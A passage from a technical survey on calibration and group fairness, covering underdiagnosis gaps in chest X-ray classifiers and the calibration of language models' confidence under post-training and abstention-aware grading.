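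| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Software labels each image from the radiologist's report, using "no finding" if it detects none of the listed diseases. "No finding" is the positive class in the study, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as "no finding". The researchers call the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate, because a hospital that used the model for triage would give these patients low priority. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as ill.

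The classifiers used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise F1. For calibrated scores, this threshold is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5, and the model can flag a patient who is more likely healthy than ill. A hospital that considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm would also choose a threshold below 0.5, but not necessarily the same one, and the gaps between patient groups might be larger or smaller there.

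In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. CheXpert and the combined data showed the same pattern for sex and age. In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but some groups were small, and the patients came from the NIH, which admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

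Groups with high underdiagnosis rates tended to have low overdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would raise both rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same inverse pattern for a model trained on images and text, with a gap of about 20 percentage points in false positive rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. But the clinic's calibrated score produced an inverse pattern too, with more false positives and fewer false negatives in the group with the higher base rate. And as in the COMPAS dispute, the groups with the worse error rate had the higher precision, since a "no finding" prediction was more often right for women and younger patients than for men and older ones.

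### The objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study could not establish why the rates differed. Groups in these datasets differ in age and in how common each disease is, and doctors may also have missed disease more often in some groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Such differences should produce unequal error rates at a single threshold, even if the same image indicates the same probability of disease in every group.

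The test labels are a harder problem because the researchers split each dataset at random, so any kind of mistake in the training labels also occurs in the test labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, and doctors missed the disease in 100 of those 400. The records then show 300 ill patients and 700 healthy ones.

| Model | Underdiagnosis by the records | Overdiagnosis by the records | True underdiagnosis |
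|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors' mistakes | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 100 of 400 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 300 | 100 of 700 | 0 of 400 |

If the test labels share the training labels' bias, a model that has learned the bias looks perfect and a correct model seems to overdiagnose. If the test labels are right, then the training labels are right too, and the model had no biased diagnoses to learn from. The labels are also noisy. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 of only 0.76. They do not claim that the models are fair.

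Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in the same journal. They had already addressed differences in prevalence in their original paper, where they argued that if a hospital's classifier misses disease more often in Black patients, those patients are at a disadvantage even if the disease is rarer among them. Both they and Bernhardt and colleagues can be right, because this argument is about harm and Bernhardt and colleagues were asking about causes.

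The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for differences in age and prevalence by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but mislabelled data needs new labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group because thresholds for small groups are hard to estimate and the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

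*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory comparisons, which look for gaps, from confirmatory ones, which must account for everything else that affects performance. It describes most well-known group comparisons as exploratory, and the 2021 chest X-ray study is easier to defend as an exploratory comparison.

### Gaps that follow the base rate

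The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, then published their own measurements in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They set one threshold per label so that the false positive rate was 20% over all patients. The table gives their results for "no finding" and for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

| Dataset and label | Patients | Base rate | AUC | TPR | FPR |
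|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | White | 29% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| | Black | 36% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | White | 27% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| | Black | 17% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| CheXpert, no finding | White | 8% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| | Black | 11% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| CheXpert, effusion | White | 41% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | Black | 33% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

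In all four comparisons, the AUCs are similar, but the group with the higher base rate has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. The models miss a larger share of disease in Black patients, even though they do not rank those patients' images noticeably worse. In MIMIC-CXR, they miss 21% of effusions in Black patients and 16% in white patients.

The gap is reversed for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports that cardiomegaly is more common in Black patients (18.3%) than in white patients (11.5%) in CheXpert. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on an extended version of the same data. It had a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.11 for Black patients, compared with 0.43 and 0.06 for white patients, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.85. This model misses enlarged hearts less often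 in Black patients, so it does not simply work worse for them.

Glocker and colleagues also resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had the same size, similar ages and the same prevalence. The gap in FPR for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from six percentage points to one in MIMIC-CXR. Matching age probably caused most of this reduction, because TPR is computed only from positive cases and FPR only from negative ones, so changing the prevalence by random resampling leaves both the same on average at a given threshold. For effusion, gaps of three and six points remained.

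Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other produced nearly the same gaps as before. Glocker and colleagues suggest that this makes the make-up of the test sets a more likely cause than bias in the model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both datasets use the same labelling software and may share its mistakes, as well as mistakes made by doctors.

### Telling the explanations apart

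A gap at one threshold has at least five possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

| Explanation | What to examine | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Different score distributions | Reliability diagram and histogram of scores for each group | Both groups lie on the diagonal, but their histograms differ |
| Miscalibration in one group | Reliability diagram for each group | One group lies off the diagonal |
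| Weaker discrimination in one group | ROC curve for each group | One group's curve is lower |
| Label errors | Independent diagnoses for a random sample of each group | The recorded labels are wrong more often in one group |
| Selective sampling | Patients in the data and patients left out | Ill and healthy patients had different chances of inclusion |

A good first step is to draw both groups' ROC curves and mark the common threshold on each. If the curves coincide but the threshold falls at different points on them, the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups, and moving one group's threshold would give both groups the same false positive and false negative rates. If one group's curve is lower throughout, no threshold can give that group error rates as good as the other's.

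The race comparisons above look like different points on similar ROC curves, but the age comparison points to a lower curve for older patients, because both of their rates were worse. In Bissoto and colleagues' data, patients over 60 had a lower TPR than younger patients (0.45 against 0.51), a higher FPR (0.08 against 0.05) and a lower AUC (0.83 against 0.88). Older patients' X-rays may be harder to read because these patients have more illnesses, so the gap does not show that the developers neglected them.

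ROC curves cannot separate the first two explanations. If a model doubled the odds it gave every patient in one group, the point for the common threshold would move along that group's curve, but only the reliability diagram would show the error. A single summary of the error rates also leaves the cause unclear. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports higher balanced error, the average of the two error rates, for patients under 40 and over 65. The cause could be weaker discrimination or a common threshold that suits those patients badly.

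The way an evaluator forms the groups can also create a gap. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort images into 15 clusters, and found larger gaps between the clusters than between recorded patient groups. In the worst cluster, the TPR and FPR were both 98%. But the algorithm used the model's own predictions, and that cluster consists of images with high scores, which pushes both rates towards 100% however good the model is.

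Label errors and selective sampling are harder to detect because they affect every plot made from the dataset. *From Detection to Mitigation* found that radiologists disagreed at similar rates for most patient groups, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps. This is evidence against random noise as a major cause, but a mistake that most radiologists share would not show up as disagreement.

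*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids the problem of biased test labels. In the training data only, the researchers relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then tested the models on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where it was hard to predict a patient's group from the image (AUC below 0.9). The network could then learn what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. The easier it was to tell the groups apart, the more accuracy fell in the mislabelled group.

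Selective sampling affects MIMIC-CXR because the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, and about 100,000 X-rays lack this information. If ill patients are twice as likely as healthy ones to enter a dataset, a score of 0.5 that is calibrated in the dataset corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% risk, among all patients. If this selection affects only one group, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 33% risk in that group and a 50% risk in the other, but reliability diagrams drawn from the dataset will look perfect for both.

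### Why the best possible predictor differs between groups

Unequal performance would remain even with correct labels, representative patients and unlimited data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* for the best possible predictor, which gives each case its true probability given the inputs. The performance to expect from this predictor in each group depends on how the groups differ.

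**Covariate shift**, described earlier as a change over time, can also be a difference between groups in their mix of inputs. For example, one group may be older, where age is one of the inputs. The best predictor is then calibrated in each group, even without using group membership. Its error rates generally differ between groups because their score distributions differ, which is the infra-marginality seen in the clinic.

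**Label shift** means that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Suppose two groups are equally large, and half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 are ill. In both groups, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones.

| | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Score if the model ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
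| No shadow | 20% | 6% | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the model that ignores group membership will flag everyone with a shadow. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20% in both groups, but its scores are too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. A model that uses group membership gives each patient the correct risk. At the same threshold, it flags only the group 1 patients with a shadow, so its TPR in group 2 falls to zero.

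**Outcome shift** means that the groups have the same mix of inputs, but the same inputs carry different risks because of something missing from the data, such as exposure to dust at work. If the model doesn't use group membership, its scores are too low for one group and too high for the other. Using group membership makes the model calibrated in both groups, but the error rates generally differ either way.

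| | Calibrated in each group, ignoring group | Equal error rates, ignoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Generally not |
| Label shift | No | Yes |
| Outcome shift | No | Generally not |

Networks can recognise race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, as Glocker and colleagues recount, so label shift may not describe these datasets well, even though disease changes how an X-ray looks. Under label shift, a network that never receives a patient's race should have equal error rates across groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs reveal the group, the best predictor behaves as if it had been told the group, so it is calibrated in each group but has unequal error rates. This could explain why the gaps in the X-ray data follow the base rates, although Glocker and colleagues caution that a network that encodes race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis.

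### Matching inputs, labels or scores

Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to find out which differences account for a gap:

1. Choose what to match: the inputs, the labels or the scores.
2. Weight each person in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same inputs, label or score belongs to the group.
3. Calculate the metric for the weighted population, which now has the group's distribution of whatever was matched.
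4. Subtract the result from the group's own metric. If the difference is zero, the matched quantity explains the gap.

In the clinic example at t = 0.4, the FPR is 0.61 in group A and 0.44 in the whole population. At the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, A has 200, 300 and 500 people and the population has 700, 600 and 700, so the weights that match the population to A's score distribution are 2/7, 1/2 and 5/7. The weighted population contains 410 healthy people, of whom 250 are flagged. Its FPR is therefore also 0.61, which means the difference in score distribution explains the whole gap.

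In the earlier example of a changed disease, only 30% of the people in B with a score of 0.5 are sick. Precision is 0.50 in B but 0.56 in the population weighted to match B's scores. The score distribution alone no longer explains B's precision, because a score of 0.5 corresponds to a different probability of disease in B.

Matching scores tests whether a score corresponds to the same risk in the group as in the population. For a model that ignores group, matching inputs tests whether group membership helps predict the outcome once the inputs are known. Matching labels tests whether ill patients and healthy patients each get the same scores in the group as elsewhere. Matching labels cannot explain a gap in TPR or FPR, because these rates do not depend on the proportions of ill and healthy patients, but it can explain a gap in accuracy or precision.

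Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew how the groups differed. Matching the groups on inputs removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the group could be inferred from the inputs. Matching on labels removed them only under label shift, and only for models that did not use group as an input. Matching on scores removed them whenever the model was calibrated in each group. Adding each person's group as an input improved log loss and net benefit, except where the other inputs already contained the relevant information. It did not improve both error rates, because lowering one often raised the other.

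Pfohl and colleagues then used US census survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For income, matching inputs explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race to the model helped little. For insurance, matching inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group. Miscalibration was minor in both tasks. In the income model, it affected the group labelled "Other". Using a separate model for each group corrected it, but adding race as an input did not. They suspect the data contained too few people from that group.

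### A poor model can pass

A model can perform badly even when the difference is zero. Suppose a network does badly on X-rays taken from front to back because its training data included too few of them, and one group has more of them than other patients do. Matching inputs gives the comparison population the same share of these images, so the network does equally badly there and the gap disappears, even though better training would have helped the group with more of these images most.

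Matching scores also doesn't show whether a better model is possible for a group. When the clinic lost a test result for group A, the remaining scores were still calibrated and would pass this check, although the clinic missed 150 more sick people. An evaluator has to test separately for a better model, for example by adding data or inputs and checking whether the group's AUC or Brier score improves.

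This comparison can also be uninformative for images, because an X-ray may reveal a patient's group almost with certainty. The weights are then close to one for members of the group and close to zero for everyone else. This makes the "matched" population nearly the same as the group itself, so the difference is near zero for any model.

### Ordinary training favours calibration

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, with no constraint concerning groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that this tends to produce calibration within groups and unequal error rates. Let ε be the amount by which a model's Brier score exceeds that of the best predictor that knows both the inputs and the group. The average gap between score and actual risk, given score and group, is then

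- at most 4√ε over the whole population, and
- at most 2√(ε/p) in a group that makes up a share p of the population.

The second bound is looser for small groups because they contribute little to the average loss. If a group's scores are all 0.1 too high but otherwise correct, its Brier score rises by 0.01. If the group is 5% of the population, the overall Brier score rises by only 0.0005, so training may not correct the error.

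Liu and colleagues measure the violation of equal treatment by outcome as the average distance between a group's mean score for positives, or for negatives, and the population's. For the best predictor, this distance is at least

(average remaining variance of the outcome / total variance of the outcome) × (average distance of group base rates from π).

In the clinic, the remaining variance is 0.187, the total variance is 0.25, and each group's base rate differs from the overall rate of 0.5 by 0.09. The bound is 0.067, and the actual distance equals it. More training data cannot remove this distance, because it comes from the base rates and from the uncertainty that remains even when the inputs are used as well as possible.

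Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on census records of 48,842 people by predicting who earned more than $50,000. A simple logistic regression was close to calibrated by race and by gender, even when neither was an input. As they added training data, the differences in calibration shrank, but the differences in scores between people from different groups with the same outcome did not.

The theorem holds only with a flexible enough model, enough data, and inputs from which the group can be approximately predicted. The overconfident image networks discussed earlier show that ordinary training does not always meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues also conclude that if ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway, calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who already considers ordinary training fair.

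Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found the same trade-off in X-ray models. Two of them, Zhang and Ghassemi, had also worked on the 2021 study. The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, some with methods for reducing gaps between groups. Under ordinary training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Several methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. But for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in FPR between age groups tended to have larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.85).

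Equal error rates at one hospital also did not reliably carry over to others. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One would expect this if error rates depend on the mix of patients.

### Calibration errors in groups of different sizes

Comparing ECE between groups is risky when the groups differ in size, because chance inflates ECE more in small samples. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in two groups, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted into 15 bins. In a group of 15,000 patients, each bin holds about 1,000 and the expected ECE is about 0.01. In a group of 600, each bin holds about 40 and the expected ECE is about 0.05. An auditor comparing these figures would wrongly conclude that the model was five times worse calibrated for the smaller group.

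Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, propose a measure that is much less sensitive to sample size. It subtracts an estimate of the squared error due to chance, and uses the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies still rise with the score and each bin has at least 10 cases. They recommend reporting each group's result with a confidence interval, alongside its reliability diagram, ROC curve and distribution of scores. These plots can also be used to distinguish the first three explanations of a gap.

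Even an unbiased measure can be too imprecise to use. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia, using a fifth of them as the test set, and could draw almost no reliable conclusions about differences between groups. With a test set of about 160,000 people for a model of depression, they found clear differences between groups, including AUCs that ranged from 0.60 to 0.75.

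A group's TPR is calculated only from its positive cases, so its precision depends on the number of positives rather than the size of the group. Bissoto and colleagues' test set had 22,281 images, but only 1,164 were of Black patients, and perhaps 200 of those showed an enlarged heart. The 95% confidence interval for the TPR for Black patients therefore ran from 0.54 to 0.66. In simulated audits, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026, *KAISEN*) found that statistical significance was more closely related to a gap's size relative to the smallest gap the audit could detect than to the size of the gap itself. An auditor who reports no significant difference for a small group should therefore also report the smallest difference the audit could have detected.

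## Language models: confidence, abstention and pooled benchmarks

For a language model, the score is the probability that its answer to a question is correct. A positive is a correct answer, so the base rate is the model's accuracy, as it was for the image networks. With calibrated scores, a user can accept the answers that score above a threshold and check the rest. But the scores are often too high, especially on hard questions, and the usual way of grading language models gives developers little reason to correct them.

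### Where the score comes from

Researchers obtain the score in three main ways. The first is to use the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is a score for answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer. The second, simpler way is to ask the model to state a percentage. The third is to sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree. If 7 of 10 samples give the answer 42, the score for 42 is 0.7, but this takes ten times as much computing as generating one answer.

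The right score also depends on when the model gives it, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*. Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts. Before it starts reasoning, the calibrated score is 0.6 for every attempt. After it has reasoned, a good score should be higher for the six successes than for the four failures, because the written reasoning may contain signs of a mistake.

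### How ECE and AUC can disagree

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a developer compares two methods of scoring those answers.

| Method | Score | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
| Varied | 0.99 | 50 | 48 |
| | 0.90 | 50 | 32 |

The constant method, like the forecaster who always said 0.3, has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. The varied method has an ECE of 0.145 because both of its scores are too high, but its AUC is 0.75. The constant method also has a slightly better Brier score (0.160 against 0.169), but recalibrating the varied scores to 0.96 and 0.64 lowers their ECE to 0 and their Brier score to 0.134.

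Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems. One method had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUC of 0.508. Their own method had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUC of 0.797. The first method's Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what a constant confidence score equal to the model's accuracy would get.

### Before and after post-training

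Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

Base models tend to be well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the pretraining loss, which is the log loss on the text. If a model's probabilities for its likelier texts were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the error. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold, but tests support the general claim. The best-known example, reprinted in the paper, is a pair of plots that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4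 on multiple-choice questions. They show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

The pattern also appears in answers of a sentence or more. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and uses their agreement as the confidence score. Base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, small ones about as well as large ones. Post-training and step-by-step reasoning could each break this calibration, though not always in the same direction. When base models reasoned through mathematics problems, their scores were too low.

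The chat format may cause part of the damage to calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested models trained for chat only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models score an answer higher when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

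*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried to get calibrated scores for five Qwen3 reasoning models by having the base model score the post-trained model's answers. Agreement among samples did better on every dataset, probably because long chains of reasoning look very different from the text that base models learn to predict.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

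Models that reason at length get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on mathematics and other subjects. The last two rows of the table show methods that also reward calibration.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUC | Maths: ECE | Other: accuracy | Other: AUC | Other: ECE |
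|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 67% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 66% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 52% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowers the ECE in mathematics from 0.42 to 0.32. If the model's scores are always too high, its average confidence equals its ECE plus its accuracy. That sum is about 98% before training and 99% after, so the ECE fell only because the model solved more problems. On other subjects, the estimated average confidence rises from about 85% to 95% while accuracy falls.

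Training can also worsen discrimination. In Finlay and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, training on correctness alone left the ECE at 0.21 but lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.50. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues saw the AUC fall steadily during training as accuracy rose. They scored answers by token probabilities and compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so a model could not raise its AUC by giving lower scores to hard questions.

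Wang and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, regardless of the scores the answers already have. A correct answer that already ranks far above the wrong ones is reinforced as much as one that ranks below them. They changed the algorithm to make larger adjustments where the ranking is wrong. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 under GRPO, at similar accuracy.

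### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. GPT-5 did best, with a smoothed ECE of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.78 when it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than either of them (55%), but its ECE was 0.45 and its AUC was 0.56.

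*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes some newer models. The table's last column gives the Brier score each model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
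| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score because Gemini's higher accuracy offset Claude's more informative confidence. Claude's confidence improved on a constant score by about twice as much as Gemini's did. The confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more useful than a constant, and Flash-Lite's was worse than a constant. A human tester had the lowest ECE in the benchmark.

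Calibration is worse on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was buried among other material. When the models stated a confidence of 90% to 100%, they were right far less often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a score in that range, whereas Fable 5 varied its scores more. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this count alone does not prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model that gives most of its answers a score of 90% can also make most of its mistakes there.

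The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.092 for a constant estimate of 10%. The selection doesn't explain the overconfidence, because calibrated scores remain calibrated when only those above 0.5 are kept. The model still settled about a tenth of a list of open problems, but its estimates were a poor guide to how many it would settle.

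### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The remedy in Lee and Lee's third row is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. Let q be the probability that an answer is correct and c the stated confidence. The expected reward is

q − [q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²].

The bracket is the expected Brier score, which is strictly proper, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals q. The expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q², which increases with q, so the reward still favors the answer most likely to be right. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model output a confidence in its reasoning, and lowers the reward when that confidence is high but the answer is wrong.

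Finlay and colleagues ask the model for one score before its reasoning and another after. They train the first to match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether the specific answer is right. On the mathematics problems, this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE to 0.03 and raised its AUC to 0.81, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with a reward for correctness alone. Swapping the two targets made little difference to that model's ECE on mathematics, but raised ECE on every unfamiliar dataset for both model sizes.

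It is less clear how far calibration carries over to new subjects. Finlay and colleagues' larger model got only 5% of answers right on SimpleQA. Their training lowered its ECE there from 0.89 to 0.40, but its confidence scores were still far too high. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA. They describe its calibration as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since both had an ECE of about 0.45. But the small model was right only 6% of the time, so its average confidence must still have been around 50%. The rise in its AUC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that some benefit of the training carried over.

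### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models give confident wrong answers partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever q is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

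Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty, and have a 25% chance of guessing right on the rest. One abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, and a developer who trains for the leaderboard will tend to produce models that guess.

A base language model can be calibrated and still state false facts. If its training data do not contain a person's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over the 365 days. Those probabilities are calibrated, but any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. They stress that this result applies only to base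 models. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", unless its developers train it not to.

### Confidence targets

Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and to grade accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

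The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when q, the model's probability of being right, exceeds the target t, so the model should answer only then. The cost formula gives the same threshold, t, because compared with abstaining, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a right one gains 1.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which must be an error.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The model that guessed now scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the one that abstained still scores 60.

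Following the target takes both calibration and discrimination, as the earlier example of 100 answers shows:

- With the constant score of 0.80, the model answers everything and earns 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points.
- With the varied scores of 0.99 and 0.90, it also answers everything and earns 20 points.
- After recalibration to 0.96 and 0.64, it answers only the first 50 questions and earns 48 − 2 × 3 = 42 points.

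The constant score was already calibrated, so recalibration cannot improve on its 20 points. The varied scores could already separate good answers from doubtful ones, but they were too high for the target to have any effect.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt stated confidence targets, because a few specialised tests of honesty will not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They accept that the scheme is crude, since it treats all errors as equally serious and ignores answers that express partial doubt. Stating the target still makes the test fairer. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, it can determine whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that usually answers, even though neither developer could see it.

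### Training models to follow a target

In January 2026, Wu and colleagues put a random target in each training question and used the penalty above as the reward. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even at a target of zero. They concluded that training on many targets at once was too noisy, so they had the model state its confidence instead and used a separate rule to withhold any answer whose confidence was below the target.

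*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. For example, half of the samples for a question might be wrong and the other half might be "I don't know".

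| Target | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.9 | −9 and 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 and +1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the model receives the same training signal whenever a group of samples contains only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three kinds were rare.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, which made training unstable, so they also multiplied all rewards by a factor that shrinks at high targets. This does not change whether answering is worthwhile, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number. They phased the factor in because using it at full strength from the start weakened the signal too much.

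Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate over eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The method also allows finer control than the stated-confidence model used for comparison, which gave scores only in steps of 0.1, so moving a threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 would not have changed which questions that model answered.

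Pooling questions across benchmarks hid a larger model's poor results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of obscure factual questions. On the pooled questions, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell short of the target by only 0.001 on average over the ten targets, because it exceeded the target on the larger, easier benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, the average shortfall was 0.368, about what one would see if 9% of the model's answers were correct at every target. The model abstained more often there than one trained on correctness alone, but apparently not on the right questions.

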